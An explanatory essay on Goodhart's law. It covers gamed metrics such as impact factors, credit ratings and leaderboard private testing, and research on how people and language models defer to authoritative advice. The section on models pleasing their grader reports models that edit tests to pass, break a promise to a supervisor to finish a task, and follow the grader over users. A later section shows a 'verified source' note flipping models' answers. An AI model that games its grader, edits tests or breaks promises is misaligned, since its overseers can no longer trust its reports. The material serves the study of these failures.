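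Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the law was a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deep analysis behind it. He also grants that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway. Luck may also have played a part. A bank that picks the steadiest of several measures will often pick one that has been steady by chance, and that measure can become less steady even if nobody tries to control it.

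The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had already noticed the problem. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the two men came to it independently. Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. For example, some American police forces came under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably hadn't committed. This corrupted the statistic and also let burglars off lightly.

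Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few precautions against error and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell thought this trust was justified because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 'Improving ratings' (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. It is catchier and much broader than Goodhart's own remark. Goodhart said only that statistical relationships tend to collapse when someone tries to exploit them.

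### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The simplest form is selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *regressional*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Choosing the highest score on an imperfect measure selects partly for quality and partly for whatever else raised the score. This happens even when everyone is honest, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to expect less of high scorers. Both claims can be right, because the correction stops a coach from expecting too much of the tallest candidate but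 doesn't identify the best player.

In the *extremal* form, the sign takes a value outside the range where people learned what it meant. Surgeons who do more operations are often better at them, so a patient might sensibly prefer one who does 200 a year to one who does 20. Extending the rule to a surgeon who does 3,000 would be a mistake, because that surgeon can't be spending much time on each patient. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same kind of failure in a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.

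The *causal* form occurs when someone acts on a sign that accompanies a quality but doesn't produce it. Good doctors often have full waiting rooms, but keeping patients waiting doesn't make a doctor better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in training AI systems. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. If an automated grader learns to reward length, the system will then produce longer answers that are no better.

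The *adversarial* form involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person who chose the measure. In the standard story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant mention this only as a supposed event. The University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview with the neuroscience researcher Oliver Braganza, describes a better-documented case. The French government of colonial Hanoi paid a reward for each rat's tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

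### What a score of 4 is worth

A simple model shows how much damage gaming does. Suppose each source's score is the sum of its quality and some random noise. Both follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and they are independent. The best estimate of a source's quality is then:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality ÷ variance of score)

Quality and noise each contribute 1 to the score's variance of 2, so a source that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Suppose sources then game the score, some much more than others, and this adds a variance of 2 that is unrelated to their quality. The score's variance rises to 4, and a source that scores 4 now has an expected quality of only 1. The score is still useful, since 1 is well above average, but someone who doesn't know about the gaming will expect twice the quality they get on average.

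Gaming also raises the top score while lowering the expected quality of the source that earns it. Without gaming, the top scorer among 100 sources has an average score of about 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. With gaming, those figures are about 5.0 and 1.25. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the best sources were improving.

The harm comes from sources inflating their scores by different amounts. If every source inflated its score by exactly 2 points, the ranking would stay the same, and anyone who knew about the inflation could subtract it. But an honest source suffers when others inflate, because readers who subtract 2 points from every score will subtract them from the honest source's score too. Sources that would prefer not to inflate their scores may therefore have to.

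A higher score always means higher expected quality in this model, but not in every model. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose one source in 100 has found a trick that adds 10 points to its score, and the only other error is the ordinary noise. A source that scores 4 almost certainly doesn't have the trick, so its expected quality is still 2. A source that scores 10 almost certainly does have it and would have scored about 0 without it, so its expected quality is about 0, which makes it a worse choice than the source that scored 4.

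### Citations and journal metrics

Researchers who can't judge a paper themselves often look at how many other papers cite it, or at the journal it appeared in. A journal's *impact factor* for a given year is the number of citations that year to anything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles it published in those years. Universities use citation counts and impact factors to decide whom to hire and promote, so editors and authors gain from raising them.

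A journal's impact factor is easy to inflate. In a 2007 editorial in *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, a specialist journal about speech and voice, Schutte and Švec cited every article the journal had published in 2005 and 2006, as an open protest against the use of impact factors. The editorial raised the journal's impact factor from 0.66 to 1.44, although the articles themselves hadn't changed.

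Wilhite and Fong (2012), in *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five of the 6,672 who replied said an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's own journal without naming any gap in their paper. The true share could be lower, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But when researchers gave in, the citations they added were not evidence of the quality of the cited articles.

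Measures of individual scientists have also become less reliable, and not necessarily because of cheating. A researcher has an *h-index* of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner examined millions of articles in four fields for *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), and found that the h-index's correlation with scientific awards had fallen substantially. They associate this with changes in authorship. The h-index gives every author full credit for a paper, so each of Hardwig's 99 physicists would receive as much credit as a sole author. When Koltun and Hafner divided the credit among the authors, the resulting index correlated much better with awards.

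Gaming does not explain all of the index's drift. Physicists form large teams because their experiments need them, so the index would have drifted even if nobody had been rewarded for a high score. But because the index gives every coauthor full credit, researchers can add a colleague's name without reducing their own credit.

The pressure can also change the research itself, as in the second part of Campbell's law. Braganza points out that people have known since the 1960s that sample sizes in some disciplines are too small to give accurate results. He thinks a key reason is that universities select scientists by their publications. A researcher who runs four small experiments can publish more papers than one who runs one large experiment, though the large experiment may be worth more.

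### Credit ratings before 2008

To sell a bundle of home loans, a bank needed investors to believe that the loans were sound. Few investors could check thousands of mortgages, and many had rules that allowed them to buy only highly rated debt, so they relied on ratings agencies. The agencies' best grade, triple-A, was supposed to mean that default was extremely unlikely. But the bank chose the agency and paid for the rating.

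The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three large credit rating agencies, gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010 only six private companies in the United States had that rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Those downgrades don't show that the payments were to blame, since an honest forecaster could also have missed the fall in house prices. Griffin and Tang (2012) offer better evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into slices so that the lower slices take the first losses. An agency's model estimates how large the safest slice can be and still deserve a triple-A rating. They found that a leading agency often allowed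 a larger triple-A slice than its own model did, and that bundles with larger adjustments to the model's figure later suffered worse downgrades.

Companies had been paying for ratings of their ordinary bonds since the 1970s, and those ratings held up much better, so payment by the seller can't be the whole explanation either. One difference is that a bank can swap loans in and out of a bundle until it just passes the rating model, while a company can't easily rebuild itself to suit one. Another is that a few large banks supplied much of the agencies' mortgage business and could take it elsewhere. The problem also took its extremal form, because models built on years of rising house prices gave little information about what would happen when prices fell across the country.

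### AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a score *R* to each model using the Bradley-Terry formula:

Pr(A beats B) = exp(*R*_A) / (exp(*R*_A) + exp(*R*_B))

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and the paper discloses this.

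To measure how much this helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first gap is well within the margin of error. On the site's published scale, a lead of 17 points means winning only about 52% of the votes. But this margin of error makes private testing useful to a company. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high. When the versions differ, some of the winner's lead will be real, because voters may prefer it.

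Companies can also train their models on the site's questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely resembles the Arena, but brought little benefit on other tasks. This is a milder problem than publishing a lucky score, since a model that is better at answering what Arena visitors ask is more useful to people like them, but the higher ranking misleads a hospital that takes it as a sign of general ability.

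Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, with no withdrawals, and limit how many private versions a company may test at once. Hays and colleagues show that publishing every score wouldn't be enough. They prove that a company can gain by openly entering extra copies of a model, provided the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy gets its own votes, so each gives the company another chance to rank first. The extra chances matter because the models are so closely matched. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model was beating the twentieth only 58% of the time.

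Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,069 and the second 1,052, the scores stand, and the company's best is 1,069. If the first scores 1,052 and the second 1,069, both get 1,052. Either way, the company's best score is the first copy's score, so entering the second copy doesn't raise it.

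Extra copies also slightly change the scores of the models they compete against, so the full result is approximate. Hays and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain by entering anything other than one copy of each model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of votes for each pair of models, so four times as many votes would halve that limit. The rule does not address training on the Arena's questions, and it assumes that every entry is public.

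### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. A trained model may do what the developers intended, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which by watching the model's behaviour.

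Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in the other's, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code with the quotation marks its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

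The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences, because in early trials they described only one party's preference and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, because a model might recognise that as a test.

They first tried the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or the company's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

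The main experiment used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that the later snapshots had simply become better at absorbing documents of any kind.

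After studying quotation marks, the researchers studied honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
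| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents as in the 87% condition, so most of the difference between the conditions came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Those documents lowered the rate to 9%, which might please a developer, but they also said that leadership wanted the task finished. The model was therefore still following the grader, and its honesty might not last where it expects a different grader or none.

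Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught a more general habit than editing tests.

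All the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training a good deal before the method worked reliably. If the method finds no grader-pleasing in a new model, the training on the documents may simply have failed. The positive results are harder to dismiss, and they weaken the case for trusting a model because it behaved well whenever a grader was scoring it.

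### When the measure is the thing itself

Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Strathern's wording makes targets sound worse than they are. The number of smallpox cases is a good measure of a government's success in eliminating the disease, and it remains one after the government makes it a target. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature without trouble. Davies thinks Goodhart's law applies only when people target something they believe is related to the outcome they want, rather than the outcome itself. He would therefore rename teaching to the test "not testing for the outcomes you want". In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he adds that Goodhart can't have opposed targets in general, because he helped advise on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting.

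One of Davies's readers replied that a government can count only the smallpox cases that someone detects and reports. It could lower that number by testing less or by threatening anyone who reports a case. Even the thermostat can be manipulated, since an office worker who feels too warm can put a cup of hot tea under it to raise its reading.

Davies accepts that such counts can be inaccurate but regards that as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. The distinction is fair for someone designing a target, because the remedies differ. A school with the wrong test needs a different test, while a health service with dishonest reports needs someone else to do the counting. The distinction matters less to an outsider deciding whether to believe the number, since in both cases the figure has improved and the thing it describes hasn't. It is also of limited help to schools because, as another reader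 noted, nobody knows how to test most of what people want from education.

The most direct way to measure a source's reliability is to count its mistakes. The blind competition that made AlphaFold2's reputation did this, and it was hard to game because the easiest way to score well was to predict the protein structures correctly. Most signs of reliability are less direct. A doctor's diploma, for instance, shows that the doctor passed certain exams years ago.

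### What makes a sign costly to fake

A sign can survive being a target if poor sources would lose by acquiring it and good ones wouldn't. Economists state the condition like this:

cost to a good source < reward for having the sign < cost to a poor source

Suppose two companies sell automatic readings of heart tracings. One is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 10%. Each can promise to pay $1,000 for every wrong reading, which would cost the first company $10 per reading on average and the second $100. If customers will pay $50 more for a reading with this guarantee, only the better company gains by offering it. The guarantee is then good evidence of accuracy, even for a patient who knows nothing about tracings.

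A guarantee stops being good evidence if the reward for offering it grows. If customers come to insist on one and will pay $150 more for it, both companies will offer it. A sign that works when little depends on it can therefore fail when a lot does, as Campbell saw with Chicago's votes and census. The guarantee's value as evidence also depends on patients finding out about wrong readings. If they notice only one in ten, the guarantee costs the worse company $10 per reading, so the company can profitably offer it even at the original $50.

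Expense alone doesn't make a sign reliable. A marble lobby costs a bad clinic as much as a good one, so it shows only that the clinic has money. Braganza gives a similar example about peacocks. According to one theory, a large tail may at first have been a useful sign of a healthy male, but peahens' preference for large tails set off an arms race, and the tails grew until their disadvantages outweighed the advantage in mating.

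It also helps if the source can't choose its judge, prepare for the exact questions or hide its failed attempts. A bank that has to accept whichever agency a regulator assigns can't look for a more lenient one. A company that has to publish all 27 scores can still advertise the best one, but readers can see the other 26 and give the best one less weight.

Using several signs helps much only if they are hard to game together. In the earlier model, a source that averages 4 on two scores with separate noise has an expected quality of about 2.7, compared with 2 for a source that scores 4 on a single measure. If the source can game both scores, but success at gaming one is unrelated to success at gaming the other, the expected quality is 1.6. If the same gaming raises both equally, it is about 1.1, barely above the 1 expected from a single gamed score. Checking a doctor's ratings on a second review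 site adds little if the doctor sends the same happy patients to both.

Braganza recommends combining measures of different aspects of the goal and adding a new one when people start neglecting something the existing measures miss. He warns that the measures can keep multiplying, so that hospitals spend ever more time on paperwork and less on patients. Davies prefers to retire measures regularly and to respond to a bad figure with an investigation instead of an automatic penalty. If a hospital expects a rise in its death rate to lead to an investigation rather than a fine, it has less reason to turn away the sickest patients.

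## How people and language models respond to authoritative answers

A lucky leaderboard score or an unearned credential causes harm only when somebody relies on it. Psychologists have measured for decades how much people rely on advice. AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models, which take in claims from users, documents and search results. In most of these experiments, a source gives a wrong answer and the researchers count how often the person or model goes along with it.

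### Advice from people and from machines

People often give too little weight to advice from other people. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, together with their own answer and another student's, and could revise. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv measured how far they moved:

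weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The average score was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5, the score for moving halfway to the advice. In a sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the student guesses 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A student who gave the advice the average weight would answer 1885, while one who moved halfway would answer 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869.

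The advisers were students too, so participants had no general reason to prefer their own guesses. Yaniv suggests that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's.

With automated aids, researchers more often worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite good evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews evidence on AI and diagnosis, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

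*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of brain scans with and without an AI system, though with only nine readers and 20 scans. In some scans that showed no aneurysm, the system marked one anyway. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the system and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

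These results don't show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. Yaniv's students had no reason to think their advisers knew more than they did, whereas an inexperienced radiologist might reasonably expect a diagnostic program to be better at the job.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects the decision to answer at all. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and an AI model that got nearly all of them wrong.

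In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings (812) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
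| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the payment (843) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers appear automatically (853) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Among unpaid participants, those who had the AI advice got 9% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 28%. So people followed the advice even when they would have answered correctly by themselves. In the second experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

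Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They asked for advice on slightly fewer questions, and those with AI advice got 14–17% of the answers right instead of 7–11%. Marcoccia and colleagues think payment made people more willing to override the advice. Looking answers up elsewhere would also have raised the scores, but they didn't record whether anyone did this. Based on the averages from the second experiment, a paid participant would still lose about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 8 cents without it.

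Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower how sure people need to be before they reply, but that threshold needn't have changed. Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever you are more than 50% sure, and paid participants with the AI were 74% sure on average. Most of them were right to answer given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the advice.

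That mistake is also easier to excuse than it looks from the scores. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn that this system was bad at film questions. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

### Showing the reasoning

Many AI systems now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, beside the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard engineering entrance exam, with answers from an AI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The table shows how often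 each group of 25 accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

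Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their study, people who saw the full reasoning judged 60% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw two-sided arguments. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by 2. People who saw no explanation judged 54% correctly, and with about 200 judgments per group, that six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two-sided arguments did lead to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

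*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had information that an AI system lacked. The researchers told participants that the system had no information about personality fit, which was crucial to the decision. Participants still agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The explanations did not supply the missing information, so the extra agreement is hard to justify. The increase was also small, and agreement was almost the same for the brief and long versions.

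Showing evidence instead of reasoning may affect people's trust in an AI system more than their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches evidence to the claims in an AI system's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the system less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several participants had little time to edit what the system had written, and a study this small could miss a real change.

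### Systems that sometimes withhold advice

An AI system could help its users by giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to such a system in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing any advice. One group always got advice. The researchers told the other group that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions this group saw the message "No advice available".

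On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of sound advice to change their answer. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, 38% of those who had always received advice took it, compared with 53% of those whose system had sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73% for those who had always received advice and 68% for those who hadn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

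Wolczynski and colleagues think confident users get tired of weighing advice against their own judgment, so a system that advises less often tires them less. But when one group saw "No advice available", the other was advised to pick a particular good option, even if they had already picked a different good one. Confident users may also stop listening to a system after it tells them to change a sound answer.

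Advice was also withheld at random, so the withholding gave users no information about when the advice was good. Confident users still became more receptive, so a developer could make a system more persuasive by having it withhold answers for no reason. Selective advice is therefore another sign of reliability that a poor source can easily copy.

### Whether users check

Most customers who ask an airline's chatbot about refunds want to finish their task, not to check its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on such users, distinguishing whether they suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. All 18 studies in its main table look at whether people act on the answer, but only six look at checking and two at suspicion. Most of the studies come from related settings such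 as quizzes and simulated advice, so it is still largely unknown how often customers check what a company's chatbot tells them.

The review suggests that some reminders to check an AI system's answers are more useful than others. General warnings do little. In one of the studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, as did links to sources, probably because they make checking easier.

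Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from outside the laboratory, which users of several chatbots had shared publicly or donated. In about 369,000 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 29% of these replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, users continued without visible doubt, though some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the records don't show. The 29% is a generous measure of checking because it includes people who only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure.

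The chatbots' answers often sounded better sourced than they were. About 32% contained phrases that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that a third of the apparent appeals to authority were false positives, which would lower the 32% to about 21%. Some links were also lost when people saved the conversations. Even so, many users would have had no link to click. When there is a link, few people seem to follow it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that fewer than 1% of people who get one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against the source.

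### How language models respond to citations

A chatbot that searches the web has to judge sources, as a human reader does. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts, to test how citations affect a model's accuracy. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or made-up citation, and the set covers all four combinations. The claims cover law, medicine, science and general knowledge. The researchers tested seven models, four of them on a sample of 15,000 prompts, and used another model to judge whether each reply was factually wrong.

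Made-up citations increased errors most when the claim was true. They raised the error rate on true claims by 3 percentage points in DeepSeek V3.2, 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 in GPT-5.4 mini and 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. The prestige of the journal named in a made-up citation made no consistent difference.

Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure "under authority pressure", which is odd because deferring to a citation attached to a true claim would reduce errors. In Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, made-up citations also reduced errors on false claims, by 7 to 14 points. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim that came with a citation. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors rose on both true and false claims, which looks more like distraction than deference.

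The marking may account for some of the effect, because the marking model couldn't look up sources and may have counted some replies as wrong for repeating an invented reference. The largest error rates, up to 78%, were for general knowledge, where even the genuine papers cited were on other subjects. AuthorityBench is therefore good evidence that citations can disturb a model's judgment, but weak evidence that models defer to them.

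### Students, professors and physicians

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line saying, without reasons, that a person thought the answer was, for example, B, and they varied that person's rank. The table shows how this line changed the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Without the line, the model got 54% of them right.

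| Who gave the hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −13 points | −2 points |
| Third-year medical student | −5 | −3 |
| Chief medical resident | +12 | −9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38 | −36 |

Mammen and colleagues found broadly the same pattern, which they call authority bias, in other models and subjects. They note that the model also became more confident in its wrong answers when a physician backed them.

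However, giving more weight to a physician than to a student is sensible. A correct hint from the physician raised this model's accuracy by 38 points and a wrong one lowered it by 36, so the hints would help as long as the physician was right at least about half the time. Real physicians should easily manage that on exam questions, so a model that ignored them would usually do worse.

The researchers read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D, without letting it write anything first. Their finding that reasoning models are just as easily swayed therefore doesn't show how these models would respond after working through the problem.

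### One note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions. They took the questions a model had answered correctly and added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a different answer. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
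| OLMo-3.1 | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4 | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

All five models with public weights changed the fewest answers when the note gave the wrong answer as a hedged suggestion, and the most when they saw the "verified" version of the same answer.

The note contains a claim of verification but no evidence for it, and doesn't name the source or identify who verified it. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can write the same words. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never gave in, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but its figure is a little less certain than the others because the researchers' software couldn't interpret nearly a quarter of its replies.

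### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*, and developers increasingly train against it. To test whether following a source is the same tendency, Kumar and Chopra compared the verified-source note with a message in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

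Some models responded very differently to the note and the user's message. Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers rose by 80 percentage points after the note and by 1 point after the message. GPT-5.4's rose by 35 points after the note and fell by 3 points after the message. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified".

The researchers also looked inside the models whose weights are public. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts in which a source backed a wrong answer, and subtracted the average for the same questions without the note. The result is a *source direction*, the typical change that the note makes. They found a *user direction* in the same way. They could then remove either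 direction while the model was working:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is a list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and h′ is what remains. If following sources and agreeing with users were the same behaviour inside the model, removing either direction should reduce both equally. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often three models gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source backs the wrong answer | When the user backs it |
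|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affected responses to the matching kind of endorsement. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel in these models. Kumar and Chopra suspect that both mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that only a small part depends on who did.

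A separate test supports them. The researchers gave the models the same claim from either "a verified expert source" or the user. Without changing the text, they shifted the models' activations for the speaker from the source's pattern towards the user's. This closed 55–61% of the gap between how readily the models followed the source and how readily they followed the user. The opposite shift made the models follow users more, and shifts applied to random words had almost no effect. The "user" in this test had no stated credentials, so the shift may have partly changed how expert the speaker seemed, not just whether the speaker was a user or a document.

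The evidence for separate behaviours is good in three model families and missing in the other two. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to the source just as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, the tested direction had no reliable effect. Whatever happens inside the models, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 resist a mistaken user but still follow a mistaken note, so a developer who tests only for sycophancy would miss this weakness.

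Removing a direction might also work as a treatment. After researchers removed a similar direction for authority, Qwen3.5 followed the wrong source on 5% of trivia questions instead of 43%. They didn't test whether the model could still learn from a correct source, and a model that ignored every source would also score well on this measure.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

Researchers plant errors in advice because people and models would otherwise make too few mistakes to study. This lets them study what happens when advice is wrong, but not how often it is wrong or whether people are better off with the advice overall.

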